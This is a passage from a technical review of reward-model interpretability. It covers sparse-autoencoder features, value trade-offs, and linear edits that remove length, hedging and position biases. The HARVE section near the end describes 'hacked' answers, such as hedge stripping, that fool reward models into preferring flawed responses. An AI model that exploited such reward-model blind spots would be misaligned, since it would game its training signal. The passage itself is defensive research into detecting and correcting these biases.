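This version of SARM, which keeps about 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8% for Skywork-Reward v0.2. Replacing the pretrained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered the result to 68.4%, so the pretrained features help. Comparing SARM with an ordinary head on the same half-depth network would test more directly whether using features raises or lowers the score.

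In Skywork-Reward, more than half of the raw margin appears in roughly the last four of 32 layers. SARM has only the first 16 layers and was trained on the same preference data, yet it is at least as accurate on this benchmark. So judging the benchmark's responses doesn't require late layers, even if Skywork-Reward uses them.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether they could adjust SARM's preferences by multiplying the head weight of the feature most associated with safe responses by a constant. Scores rose for the chosen responses to safety prompts and barely changed elsewhere. The formula implies that changing $w_i$ changes a score by $f_i$ times the change in weight, so scores stay the same for responses where $f_i$ is zero. The experiment therefore measures where the feature is active and doesn't test whether a policy trained on the adjusted scores would be safer.

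In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to build a reward model from an unmodified chat model. They compared how often each feature fired on chosen and rejected responses, and took the 128 that most favoured each side. They then projected the chat model's hidden state onto these 256 feature directions and trained only a small network, with 0.13 million weights, on the results. On Gemma-2-9B, with about 1,000 training pairs for each of two safety datasets and TruthfulQA, its accuracy was close to that of reward models with hundreds of times as many trainable weights.

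Their control experiments show how little of this depends on the features:

| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projections onto selected SAE directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Projections onto random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Activations of SAE features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Whole hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Random directions came within 3 points of the selected ones. A few hundred random projections preserve much of the information about distances between hidden states, which may be enough for these tasks. The whole hidden state did as well as the selected directions or slightly better. Liu and colleagues argue that the selected directions hold up better on new data, because policies trained with them outperformed policies trained with the whole state, though by only 0.3 to 1.2 points.

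SparseRM is also harder to interpret than SARM. A projection onto one feature's direction includes contributions from every other feature whose direction overlaps with it, and the small network then combines the projections nonlinearly, so the score is not a sum over features.

### Labels that fit only some of the examples

A feature-level explanation is unreliable if the features are labelled inaccurately. SARM's feature 60427 is labelled "ethical considerations" and has a positive weight, but one of the three texts listed for it is the stock closing line "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." If the feature often fires on such lines, SARM may be rewarding polite endings. Another feature is labelled "derogatory and offensive", but one of its listed texts is advice to live frugally and change address often.

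Some labels in SAFER conflict with the features' signs. Shi and colleagues list feature 11702 among the unsafe features but describe it as firing on text about avoiding violence and showing respect. In one of their examples, the rejected response refuses to give video game tips because backstabbing is unsafe. The feature might respond to needless refusals. That would explain why it fires more on rejected responses, but it would also make "harmful or unsafe content" a misleading name.

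People make similar mistakes. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), annotators often named a feature after a topic, such as politics, and overlooked a grammatical pattern, such as plural nouns. They gave randomly chosen features an average of 52.8 out of 100 for interpretability. Labels based on a feature's strongest activations also miss its weak activations on ordinary text, which contribute to the reward score too.

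A correct label doesn't show that the feature affects the score. The extended version of *SparseRM* (2025) labels top features on TruthfulQA with phrases such as "negation or disagreement" and "wrong, untrue remarks", and takes these labels as evidence that the chat model judges whether statements are true. But TruthfulQA's questions are about common misconceptions, so true answers may often contain a denial. A negation feature could therefore separate true answers from false ones even if the model doesn't judge whether they are true.

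Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, checked for this kind of shortcut. They trained an SAE on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary language model, as it processed 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from reinforcement learning runs. A selected group of features separated the two sets cleanly. But a simple classifier using only words and phrases ranked a random high-reward solution above a random low-reward one about 83% of the time. Using only length, whether the reasoning block was closed and whether the final answer was boxed gave about 70%, though this figure varied a lot between test splits. Nearly all the high-reward solutions had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones.

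The features mostly tracked whether a solution was complete. They can't have caused the rewards, because Llama had no part in assigning them. Inside a reward model, a feature could likewise fire mainly on chosen responses without contributing to the margin.

### Do a few features carry most of the margin?

Nadaf proposed two tests as the next priority but had not run either. One would check whether a small set of features has unusually large alignments with $w_r$. The other would check whether the top features together explain most of the variation in scores on new responses.

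Each feature's share of the margin would be a better test than its alignment alone or its contribution to the variation in scores. A feature with an alignment of 5 adds nothing to the margin if it fires equally on both responses, and little on average if it fires once in 10,000 responses. Much of the variation in scores may be between prompts, which the training loss doesn't constrain. In the Canberra example, the correct-fact feature supplies 80% of the margin, and adding the doubt feature brings the total to 104%, because the full-sentence feature slightly reduces the margin.

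The existing experiments give only hints. Sun and colleagues suppressed ten formatting features in six reward models, and accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on pairs in which style favours the worse response, so a few features may account for much of the preference for formatting. But removing several features from the GPT-J model often failed to close the gap between two responses, and the refusal-related feature in SAFER seems to add only about 0.26 to a typical chosen score. SparseRM became less accurate with fewer than 128 features per side, but random directions did nearly as well, so that number may reflect how many measurements the small network needs.

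The test is easiest to run on SARM, because its shares are exact and require no further SAE training. At most 384 of the 65,536 features can be active in a pair, so some sparsity is guaranteed. The test should measure how many of those 384 are needed to come within, say, 10% of the margin, and whether the same features suffice for most pairs. If the same twenty features worked for every pair, they would give a short list of what the model rewards, whereas a different twenty for each pair would explain individual scores without simplifying the overall preference.

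The count would also depend on the SAE. In the GPT-J study, one feature fired on repeated text and another on the punctuation after it, so a single penalty for repetition was spread over at least two features. Larger dictionaries tend to split concepts into more features, so the test should cover several sizes and group features with similar directions before counting them.

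## Several values in one score

Correct facts, refusals and a polite tone all affect the same score, so a response can make up for a loss on one value with a gain on another. The reward direction determines how large that gain must be. Training a reward model on several values at once could also make it worse at judging each of them.

### A rate of exchange between values

Suppose that safety varies along one direction in the final hidden state, $v_s$, and helpfulness along another, $v_h$, at right angles to it. If the chosen response is ahead by $a$ units of safety and $b$ units of helpfulness, and the responses differ in no other way that affects the score, the margin is

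$$m = a\,(w_r^\top v_s) + b\,(w_r^\top v_h) .$$

If the two projections are 2 and 1, one unit of safety is worth two units of helpfulness, whatever the prompt.

People don't trade values at a constant rate. For a question about mixing household chemicals, labellers might choose a cautious response that is one unit safer and one unit less helpful than the rejected one. For a question about treating a minor burn, they might choose specific advice that is one unit less safe and one unit more helpful. The difference vectors of these two pairs are opposites, so their margins add up to zero along any reward direction, and no direction ranks both pairs correctly.

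ArmoRM's gate can give both pairs a positive margin because it sets the weights separately for each prompt. The margin is 0.6 on the chemicals prompt with weights of 0.8 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, and 0.4 on the burn prompt with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. Wang and colleagues added the gate because they considered fixed weights too rigid for such cases.

A reward model with a single direction has another way to weight values differently depending on the prompt. The direction fixes the trade-off between values only as they appear in the final hidden state, and every earlier layer has access to the prompt. On a harmless prompt, those layers could write a smaller difference in safety into the final state, which would have the same effect as giving safety a lower weight.

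ArmoRM's benchmark results show how much the readout alone can matter. On a version of RewardBench with an extra section of older test sets, ArmoRM scored 89.0, while the older reward model that supplies its hidden states scored 83.6. ArmoRM was about 11 points more accurate on reasoning and 12 on harder chat, but 2.5 points less accurate on ordinary chat. Wang and colleagues did not test the 19 objectives with fixed weights, so some or all of the gain may come from the new objectives rather than the gate. Skywork-Reward, which uses one fixed direction, is slightly more accurate than ArmoRM, so high accuracy on this benchmark doesn't require a gate.

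### Training on one value or on both

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) compared reward models trained on one value with models trained on two. They used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which has separate sets of preference pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness. From each of six base models, they trained a helpful specialist, a harmless specialist and a mixed model on all the pairs. The base models were three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, a family of small open models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 54 reward models.

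RewardBench includes two sets of prompts that clearly show the difference between them. One contains harmful requests, and the chosen response is a refusal. The other contains safe requests that only sound harmful, such as how to kill a computer process, and the chosen response is an answer. The table gives average accuracy, and the last column is the mean of the other two.

| Trained on | Harmful requests | Safe requests | Mean |
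|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless pairs | 98.7 | 5.8 | 52.2 |
| Helpful pairs | 11.5 | 91.4 | 51.4 |
| Both | 86.1 | 63.9 | 75.0 |

A model that always gave refusals the higher score would get 100 and 0. The harmless specialist comes close to this, and the helpful specialist comes close to the reverse. Neither has learned much about when a refusal is appropriate. The mixed models have learned some of this distinction, even though they have a single reward direction and no gate.

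Tanwar and Atanasova put more emphasis on what mixed training loses. They measure behavioural retention, which is the share of cases that the mixed model got right out of those that at least one specialist got right. It averaged 57% over 17 helpfulness tasks and 62% over 8 harmlessness tasks. They interpret the shortfall as interference between the two values.

This measure sets a very high standard when the specialists disagree. On the harmful requests above, one specialist favours refusals and the other favours answers, so between them they get nearly every pair right, and retention (86.4%) is almost the same as the mixed model's accuracy (86.1%). A model could match both specialists on every task only by favouring refusals in exactly the right cases.

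Much of the low retention on helpfulness comes from four adversarial sets, in which the wrong response looks attractive but doesn't follow the instruction. The harmless specialists got 64–74% of these pairs right, the helpful specialists 21–41% and the mixed models 21–43%. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a model more robust to misleading responses. But the harmless specialists got only 18% right on an easy set where the chosen response came from a much stronger chat model. They may instead give low scores to responses that look helpful, which would help on the adversarial sets but hurt on the easy one. Across all 17 helpfulness tasks, the mixed models averaged about 50%, compared with 51% for the helpful specialists.

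Accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF pairs is better evidence that mixing has a drawback. For all six base models, the mixed model was less accurate on its mixture of pairs than either specialist was on its own kind of pair. The table shows how far the mixed model fell below the less accurate specialist.

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 5.9 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| GPT-2 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

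In SmolLM2, the gap nearly disappears at 1.7 billion parameters, which is consistent with small networks lacking the capacity to learn both values. GPT-2 doesn't show the same trend, although the accuracy of its largest mixed model varied a lot between seeds. The study tested no model larger than 1.7 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether an 8-billion-parameter model would lose any accuracy.

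The mixed models' scores were also closer to zero than the specialists', even on pairs they ranked correctly. Tanwar and Atanasova describe this as weaker calibration, but narrower margins may be appropriate for a less accurate model. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the best constant margin is 1.10 for pairs that a model ranks correctly 75% of the time and 0.62 for pairs it ranks correctly 65% of the time.

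### Neurons for helpfulness and harmlessness

To find where the two values might interfere, Tanwar and Atanasova examined individual neurons in the MLP sublayers. Each neuron has an activation, a number that determines how much of a fixed vector the neuron adds to the residual stream. For each specialist, they averaged every neuron's activation over pairs of the kind the specialist was trained on. They call the 10% of neurons with the highest averages "objective-specific neurons."

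Setting these neurons to zero lowered the helpful specialists' accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points on average, and the harmless specialists' accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12. The helpful specialists' accuracy on harmlessness tasks rose by about 5 points, and the harmless specialists' accuracy on helpfulness tasks rose by less. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the neurons support one value and often suppress the other.

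The results for individual tasks suggest a simpler explanation. The 12-point drop is an average of losses of 22 to 30 points on six tasks and gains of about 25 points on the two where the model should prefer an answer to a refusal. On the sets in the first table, the harmless specialists fell from 98.7% to 71.2% on harmful requests and rose from 5.8% to 32.8% on safe ones. The helpful specialists rose from 11.5% to 27.5% on harmful requests and fell from 91.4% to 70.1% on safe ones. All four figures moved towards 50%, the level of random guessing. Any damage that blurs the differences between scores would have this effect, whatever the neurons represent.

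Removing randomly chosen neurons did less damage, but most of those neurons are less active, so removing them changes the residual stream less. A fairer control would disturb the MLP outputs by the same amount in random directions. Results also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. The harmless specialist lost 24 points on harmlessness tasks in the largest SmolLM2 model but none in the largest GPT-2 model.

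Many of the neurons were the same for both values. Tanwar and Atanasova divided the number of neurons in both lists by the number in at least one, which gave about 50% for the helpful and harmless specialists. Random lists with the same share of neurons in each layer gave 30%, a high baseline because the selected neurons were mostly in the last third of the network. The exact number of shared neurons is unclear. At 50%, two lists that each hold a tenth of all neurons would share 6.7% of all neurons, but Tanwar and Atanasova report under 5%.

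Some overlap is likely even if the neurons have nothing to do with preferences. Both specialists start from the same base model, and a neuron that is very active on any English text would appear on both lists. The ranking also averages activations over chosen and rejected responses, whereas a neuron's direct effect on the margin depends on how its activation differs between them.

In the mixed models, removing the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Removing the neurons that appear on only one list lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. However, at an overlap of 50%, the shared group is twice as large as either of the other groups, so a fair comparison would require groups of equal size.

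In the last experiment, Tanwar and Atanasova used activation patching to copy the shared neurons' activations from each specialist into the mixed model. They scored the result +1 if the two changes moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect.

| Neurons patched | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by both lists | −0.50 | −0.04 |
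| Random, for comparison with shared | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| On one list only | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Random, for comparison with one list only | 0.00 | 0.02 |

If every change had some effect, a score of −0.50 would mean that the specialists pulled the mixed model in opposite directions three times out of four. The helpfulness tasks showed no consistent pattern. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the two values compete for the same neurons and that this lowers the mixed models' accuracy.

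The opposite effects on harmlessness tasks don't establish competition for neurons. The specialists rank refusals in opposite ways, so copying any of their activations that affect refusal scores should push the mixed model in opposite directions. The result shows that the shared neurons carry some of what distinguishes the specialists, but not that the mixed model's own use of them causes its mistakes. A better test would be to train mixed models with more neurons per layer on the same pairs. If competition for neurons causes the mistakes, both the overlap and the loss of accuracy should shrink.

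### Overlap in Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM

Nadaf made a coarser comparison in the two 8-billion-parameter models, listing the ten components that contributed most to the score for each of helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. The overlap between two lists is again the number of components in both, divided by the number in either. On Skywork-Reward, the overlap averaged 0.88 and ranged from 0.82 to 1.00. On ArmoRM, each value's average overlap was between 0.50 and 0.58, and individual overlaps ranged from 0.43 to 0.67.

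Each list has ten components, so an overlap of 0.82 means that two lists share nine, and 0.43 means that they share six. Any two of Skywork-Reward's lists therefore share nine or all ten, and any two of ArmoRM's share six to eight. Two random lists would share one or two components.

Nadaf concludes that Skywork-Reward uses the same circuits for every value, while ArmoRM uses circuits specific to each value. But the analysis treats each attention or MLP sublayer as a single component, so the last MLP could score safety and helpfulness with entirely different neurons and still count as part of both circuits. The late MLPs may also appear in every circuit because their outputs are large.

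As with the crystallisation depths, ArmoRM's 19 objectives are unlikely to explain its lower overlap, because its layers come from a single-score model. ArmoRM's contributions may be harder to rank reliably. To check this, Nadaf could split the helpfulness pairs into two random halves and compare the top ten components for each half. If the halves shared only seven components, unreliable ranking would be enough to explain the overlaps between values.

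Nadaf also extracted a direction for each value, in much the same way as for the six concepts. The cosines between these directions were all positive, from 0.53 to 0.92 on Skywork-Reward and from 0.34 to 0.95 on ArmoRM, so Nadaf's library reports no conflict between values in either model.

Some positive alignment is inevitable if the preferred responses score higher, since every concept direction then points partly along $w_r$. This effect is probably small. Skywork-Reward's concept directions had cosines of about 0.3 with $w_r$, and two directions that shared only their component along $w_r$ would have a cosine of about 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 with each other. Most of the alignment must then come from something else that the preferred responses share, such as better writing or greater length.

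Positive cosines between averages also don't rule out conflicts on individual pairs. If the chosen response is both safer and more helpful in nine pairs out of ten, the average directions will point the same way, but the chemicals and burn prompts would still need opposite trade-offs. Detecting such conflicts requires pairs in which the chosen response is better on one value and worse on the other.

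### ArmoRM's labelled objectives

ArmoRM scores each objective separately, so researchers can measure directly how far the model separates one value from another. In an informal audit posted on an online forum, a researcher compared the 19 scores on the 1,600 responses in 800 preference pairs from HH-RLHF. Helpfulness and correctness had a rank correlation of 0.94. Of the 171 pairs of objectives, 25 had correlations above 0.7.

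The audit's labels are not fully reliable. ArmoRM's model card, *ArmoRM Llama3 8B v0.1*, lists all 19 objectives, and four of the audit's labels (engagement, relevance, depth and harmlessness) are not on the list. Only one listed objective concerns safety, so at least one label must be wrong in the audit's reported correlation of 0.84 between "safety" and "harmlessness". Helpfulness and correctness are both listed, so the reported correlation of 0.94 between them is more credible, but it still depends on the researcher having matched names to outputs correctly.

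Some high correlations follow from ArmoRM's design, which includes two helpfulness objectives and several overall quality ratings. Wang and colleagues kept similar objectives separate because different judges had rated them by different rules. People rated one of the source datasets, and GPT-4 rated another. A high correlation between the two helpfulness scores would show that the judges largely agreed.

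The audit also found that the objectives' weight vectors were close to right angles to one another, which may seem to conflict with the high correlations. But the correlation between two scores also depends on how the hidden states vary. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, the ordinary correlation between objectives $i$ and $j$ is

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{w_i^\top \Sigma\, w_j}{\sqrt{(w_i^\top \Sigma\, w_i)(w_j^\top \Sigma\, w_j)}} .$$

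If two objectives have the weight vectors (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3), the cosine between the vectors is only 0.1. But if the three coordinates vary independently, the first with a variance of 100 and the others with a variance of 1, the two scores have a correlation of 100/109, or 0.92. Both objectives give the first coordinate a small weight, but it varies so much that it dominates both scores.

That first coordinate could be general quality. The researcher attributes the correlations to Llama's pretraining, assuming that safety and helpfulness usually occur together in the pretraining data. Reward training is an equally plausible source, because the frozen network had already learned to separate good responses from bad ones along a single direction. Fitting the same 19 objectives to the original chat model's hidden states would help distinguish these explanations. Length may also contribute,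 since most objectives correlated with verbosity before ArmoRM's correction.

The training data also doesn't determine how safety and helpfulness relate. Each response has ratings only from its source dataset, and the dataset with safety ratings has no others. The linear layer was therefore never trained on a safe but unhelpful response rated on both scales.

To distinguish mislabelled objectives from values that usually occur together, a researcher needs responses that differ in one value but little in the others. The audit included such a test, using another dataset with human ratings from 0 to 4. The responses in each pair differed by at least 2 points on one quality and by at most 1 on the others. ArmoRM's verbosity score was higher for the wordier response in 95% of 200 pairs, and its complexity score was higher for the more complex one in 86% of 35 pairs. Those labels fit, even though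 the two scores had a correlation of 0.77 on HH-RLHF.

The results for helpfulness and correctness were weaker, at 67% and 65%. Four other objectives scored 71–72% on the helpfulness pairs, slightly better than helpfulness itself, although with 200 pairs these differences could be due to chance. The helpfulness score does track helpfulness, but there is little evidence that it tracks anything distinct from general quality. Helpfulness and correctness also overlap in meaning, since a wrong answer is rarely helpful.

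On the original HH-RLHF pairs, the helpfulness score was higher for the chosen response only 43% of the time. The researcher attributes this to the test data rather than the objective, because the two responses in a pair usually differ in several qualities. The sample also mixed helpfulness pairs with harmlessness pairs, in which the chosen response may well be a refusal. An accurate helpfulness score should often favour the rejected response in those harmlessness pairs, as Tanwar and Atanasova's helpful specialists did on harmful requests.

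Whatever its cause, a correlation of 0.94 limits how much the gate can change the total by moving weight between correctness and helpfulness. If two scores have the same spread and this correlation, their difference has a standard deviation only about a third as large as either score's. Moving a tenth of the gate's weight from correctness to helpfulness would then typically change the total by about 3% of one score's standard deviation. Shifting weight from helpfulness to a less correlated objective would change the ranking of responses much more.

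## Finding and removing shortcuts in the readout

Wang and colleagues corrected ArmoRM's objectives for verbosity while building the model. A developer can attempt a similar repair on a finished reward model without retraining it. The developer first uses examples to estimate a bias direction, which is a direction in the final hidden states that tracks an unwanted cue such as length or hedging. The developer then stops the reward head from responding to that direction.

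### Estimating and removing a bias direction

To find a direction for hedging, Fein and colleagues wrote pairs of responses that give the same answer to the same question. One response states the answer directly, and the other begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They averaged the final hidden states of each kind, subtracted one average from the other, and rescaled the result to length 1, much as Nadaf did for concept directions:

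$$p = \frac{\bar h_{\text{hedged}} - \bar h_{\text{direct}}}{\|\bar h_{\text{hedged}} - \bar h_{\text{direct}}\|} .$$

To remove the cue, they subtract each hidden state's component along $p$, a step called null-space projection:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p .$$

The strength $\alpha$ is usually 1, which removes the whole component. Since $p^\top h$ is just a number, the new score (leaving out the constant $b_r$) is

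$$w_r^\top h_{\text{new}} = w_r^\top h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)(w_r^\top p) = \big(w_r - \alpha\,(w_r^\top p)\,p\big)^\top h .$$

The right-hand side is the score that an edited head, $w_{\text{new}} = w_r - \alpha\,(w_r^\top p)\,p$, gives to the original hidden state. Removing a direction from every final hidden state therefore gives the same scores as removing it once from the reward direction. To remove several directions, a developer first replaces them with perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space, then subtracts the component of $w_r$ along each. The proof applies only to edits made after the last layer, where only the head remains. An earlier edit also changes what the later layers compute, and in general no change to $w_r$ would have the same effect.

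For a small example, take the head from the Australia example, with weights (2, −1, 0) and $b_r = 1$. Suppose that in two contrasting pairs, the hedged state minus the direct state is (−0.8, 0.6, 0.5) and (−0.4, 1.0, −0.5). The average is (−0.6, 0.8, 0), which already has length 1, so it is $p$. The head's response to this direction is $w_r^\top p = -1.2 - 0.8 = -2$, so each unit of hedging costs 2 points. Removing the direction at strength 1 gives

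$$w_{\text{new}} = (2, -1, 0) + 2\,(-0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, 0.6, 0) .$$

Now suppose hedging the "Canberra" answer moves its hidden state 1.5 units along $p$, from (1.5, 0.5, 3) to (0.6, 1.7, 3). The "Sydney" answer stays at (0.5, 1, −2).

| Response | Original head (2, −1, 0) | Strength 1 (0.8, 0.6, 0) | Strength 1.5 (0.2, 1.4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra", direct | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| "Canberra", hedged | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
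| "Sydney", direct | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The original head ranks the hedged correct answer below the wrong one. At strength 1, hedging has no effect on the score, and both versions of the correct answer rank above the wrong one. But the margin between the two direct answers shrinks from 2.5 to 0.5, because 2 points of it came from their difference along $p$. At strength 1.5, hedging raises the score, and the direct correct answer ranks below the wrong one.

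The head's response to the removed direction after the edit is

$$w_{\text{new}}^\top p = (1-\alpha)\,w_r^\top p .$$

At strength 1, this is zero. The average score difference between hedged and direct responses is then also zero on the pairs used to estimate $p$, because their average difference vector points along $p$. In the example, hedging originally lowered the score by 2.2 in one pair and 1.8 in the other. After the edit, it lowers the score by 0.28 in one pair and raises it by 0.28 in the other. The edit guarantees a zero average on these pairs, so testing whether it works requires new responses.

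### Hedging, length and position

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. Four are recent and rank near the top of RewardBench 2. Three of these are from Skywork's second generation and one is from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). The fifth is an older model built on DeBERTa. Most of the tests used questions with known answers from four datasets, with separate questions to estimate the directions and to test them.

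The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not. It also shows how often each model preferred a correct solution to a school maths problem over a wrong one, broken down by the length of the correct solution.

| Reward model | Loss from hedging, before | Loss from hedging, after | Short correct solution, before | Long correct solution, before | Long correct solution, after |
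|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 23.1 | 1.8 | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 22.6 | 0.5 | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 27.1 | 0.8 | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

Hedging lowered a response's score by an average of 22.6 points before the edit and by almost nothing afterwards. The edited models still scored direct and hedged answers differently on some questions. On general-knowledge questions from the MMLU dataset, Skywork-Llama originally preferred the direct version of a correct answer to the hedged version about 99% of the time, whether or not it ranked the unhedged answers correctly. After the edit, it preferred the direct version 65% of the time on questions it ranked correctly and 34% of the time on questions it got wrong. The constant penalty for hedging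 had hidden this difference, which is a useful signal of the model's uncertainty.

For the length test, a Llama chat model wrote correct and incorrect solutions of about 170 to 180 words, then expanded the correct ones to an average of 477 words. The DeBERTa model strongly favoured longer solutions and performed at about chance once that preference was removed. The four recent models had the opposite bias and were 7 to 25 points less accurate when the correct solution was long. Penalising padding may be reasonable, but it shouldn't make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one. Fein and colleagues suggest that efforts to remove a preference for long answers from the training data went too far.

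Whether a model penalises length also depends on the responses. On RewardBench 2, the recent models' scores correlated positively with length (0.27 to 0.47), and the length edit raised these correlations slightly. Longer responses may simply be better on that benchmark.

A model has position bias when its accuracy depends on where the correct option appears in a list. The edit reduced this bias on multiple-choice questions in three of the five models. On the maths questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points, but Skywork-Llama's stayed at about 7.6.

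Nadaf also gives bias scores for Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, but each score rests on only one to three pairs.

### Effects on accuracy and margins

The edits barely changed accuracy on RewardBench 2. The five models averaged 70.1% before any edit and between 69.3% and 70.1% after removing length, position, hedging or all three. Fein and colleagues tested whether accuracy had fallen by less than 5 points, which is a generous threshold because the top five models on the leaderboard span about 5 points. But the largest drop for any one model and edit was about 2 points.

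Margins changed much more than accuracy did. In one of the Skywork models, removing the hedging direction reduced the average gap between chosen and rejected scores from 20.2 to 5.2, while accuracy changed by only 0.1 points. By the margin formula, about three quarters of that model's average margin lay along this one direction. Fein and colleagues consider narrower margins consistent with removing spurious contributions to the score. The direction may also carry useful information, such as general answer quality, that other directions duplicate well enough to preserve the ranking.

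Changing the scale of the scores doesn't affect accuracy, but it does affect reinforcement learning. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing the usual penalty for drifting from the original policy by that constant. If an edit divides every score by four, the policy trains as if the penalty were four times stronger.

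Fein and colleagues also tested the length edit in best-of-64 sampling. A small Llama model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and each reward model picked one before the edit and one after. On 512 open-ended prompts, the average absolute correlation between score and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. A judge that adjusts for length preferred the edited model's picks for four of the five reward models, with win rates of 51.5% to 54.4%. For the fifth, AllenAI-Llama, the win rate was 46.2%, so the edit made its picks worse by this measure.

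On maths problems, average best-of-64 accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of this gain came from the DeBERTa model, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The average for the four recent models stayed at 69.4%.

### Is one direction enough?

Fein and colleagues distinguish low-complexity biases (length, hedging and position), which a linear edit can largely correct, from high-complexity biases (sycophancy and model style), which are entangled with useful information.

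They checked this division without relying on the edits by using iterative null-space projection, which trains a linear classifier to tell two kinds of response apart, removes the direction it used, and trains a new classifier on what remains. The table gives the range of AUC across the five models. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so chance is 0.5.

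| Cue | Before removal | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedging | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Model style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Sycophancy | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

For hedging, one direction contained nearly all the information a linear classifier could use. The length result of 0.77 came from the smallest Skywork model, which seems to represent length along several directions.

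The results for style don't clearly support the division. In four of the five models, the AUC for style fell to about 0.54 after one removal, just as it did for position. Fein and colleagues argue that no single global correction can work for style, but they don't report trying to remove a style direction.

Their other evidence on style is correlational. For 4,800 responses, they calculated the likelihood that each of ten language models assigned to the text, relative to the other nine, and correlated this with the reward scores. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but those for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were positive in all five reward models, ranging from 0.18 to 0.37. Because the test didn't hold quality constant, the reward models may be rewarding that model's style, or the text it assigns a relatively high likelihood may be better.

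For length and hedging, the classifier had to detect whether the cue was present, but for sycophancy it had to distinguish agreement with a correct claim from agreement with a false one. Low accuracy on the sycophancy test means that the two kinds of agreement look alike in the final hidden state, though agreement itself may still have a direction.

### Directions from pairs that fool the model

*HARVE* applies the same edit directly to the reward head, but chooses its directions differently. The full benchmark that Liu and colleagues built contains 1,203 pairs of good and "hacked" answers. For the 784 pairs about law, policy and compliance, GPT-5-mini rewrote good answers to add flaws, and law students reviewed the results under attorney supervision. The other 419 pairs came from an existing instruction-following benchmark.

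Eight reward models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of the test pairs. Removing caveats (hedge stripping) was among the flaws most effective at misleading them. The 3-billion-parameter GRM-Llama-3.2 scored the good answer higher in only 21% of the hedge-stripping pairs, which fits the bias against hedging that Fein and colleagues found.

For each reward model, HARVE works as follows:

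1. For each of the three or four kinds of flaw that the model handles worst, average the hacked-minus-good difference in final hidden state over the training pairs that fooled the model, and rescale it to length 1.
2. Find the space that the resulting directions span, and let $P$ be the matrix that projects a vector onto it.
3. Replace the head with $w_{\text{new}} = w_r - \alpha P w_r$, using other pairs to choose the strength $\alpha$.

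The directions are estimated from very little data. On average, about 9 of 20 training pairs fooled a model, and some directions come from only three pairs. The edit can also be large. In the smaller InternLM2 model, one direction had a cosine of 0.68 with $w_r$, so removing it alone cuts the head's squared length by nearly half.

The table shows the strength chosen for each model and the change in accuracy in percentage points. RM-Bench is a separate benchmark covering chat, code, maths and safety, and the results are for its hard section.

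| Reward model | Strength $\alpha$ | Targeted flaws | Other flaws | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 0.6B | 1.25 | +32.3 | +4.4 | +5.1 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 1.10 | +20.0 | +1.2 | −0.1 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 3B | 1.25 | +36.4 | −0.4 | +3.6 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 3B | 1.25 | +17.3 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 2.50 | +22.4 | +4.2 | +20.7 |
| FsfairX-Llama-3 8B | 1.75 | +29.5 | +0.9 | +3.9 |
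| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 8B | 1.10 | +18.5 | −1.6 | +6.5 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1.60 | +15.2 | −1.9 | +1.1 |

Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 21.1 points on the targeted flaws, although their results for the eight models average 24.0. They also say that accuracy on other flaws improved in every model, but it fell in three. Some individual losses were larger than the averages suggest. GRM's accuracy on RM-Bench maths fell from 36.2% to 28.9%, and the smallest Skywork model lost 7 points on code. For Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1, the model that Nadaf studied, accuracy on polished answers with hidden errors fell from 84.5% to 79.8%.

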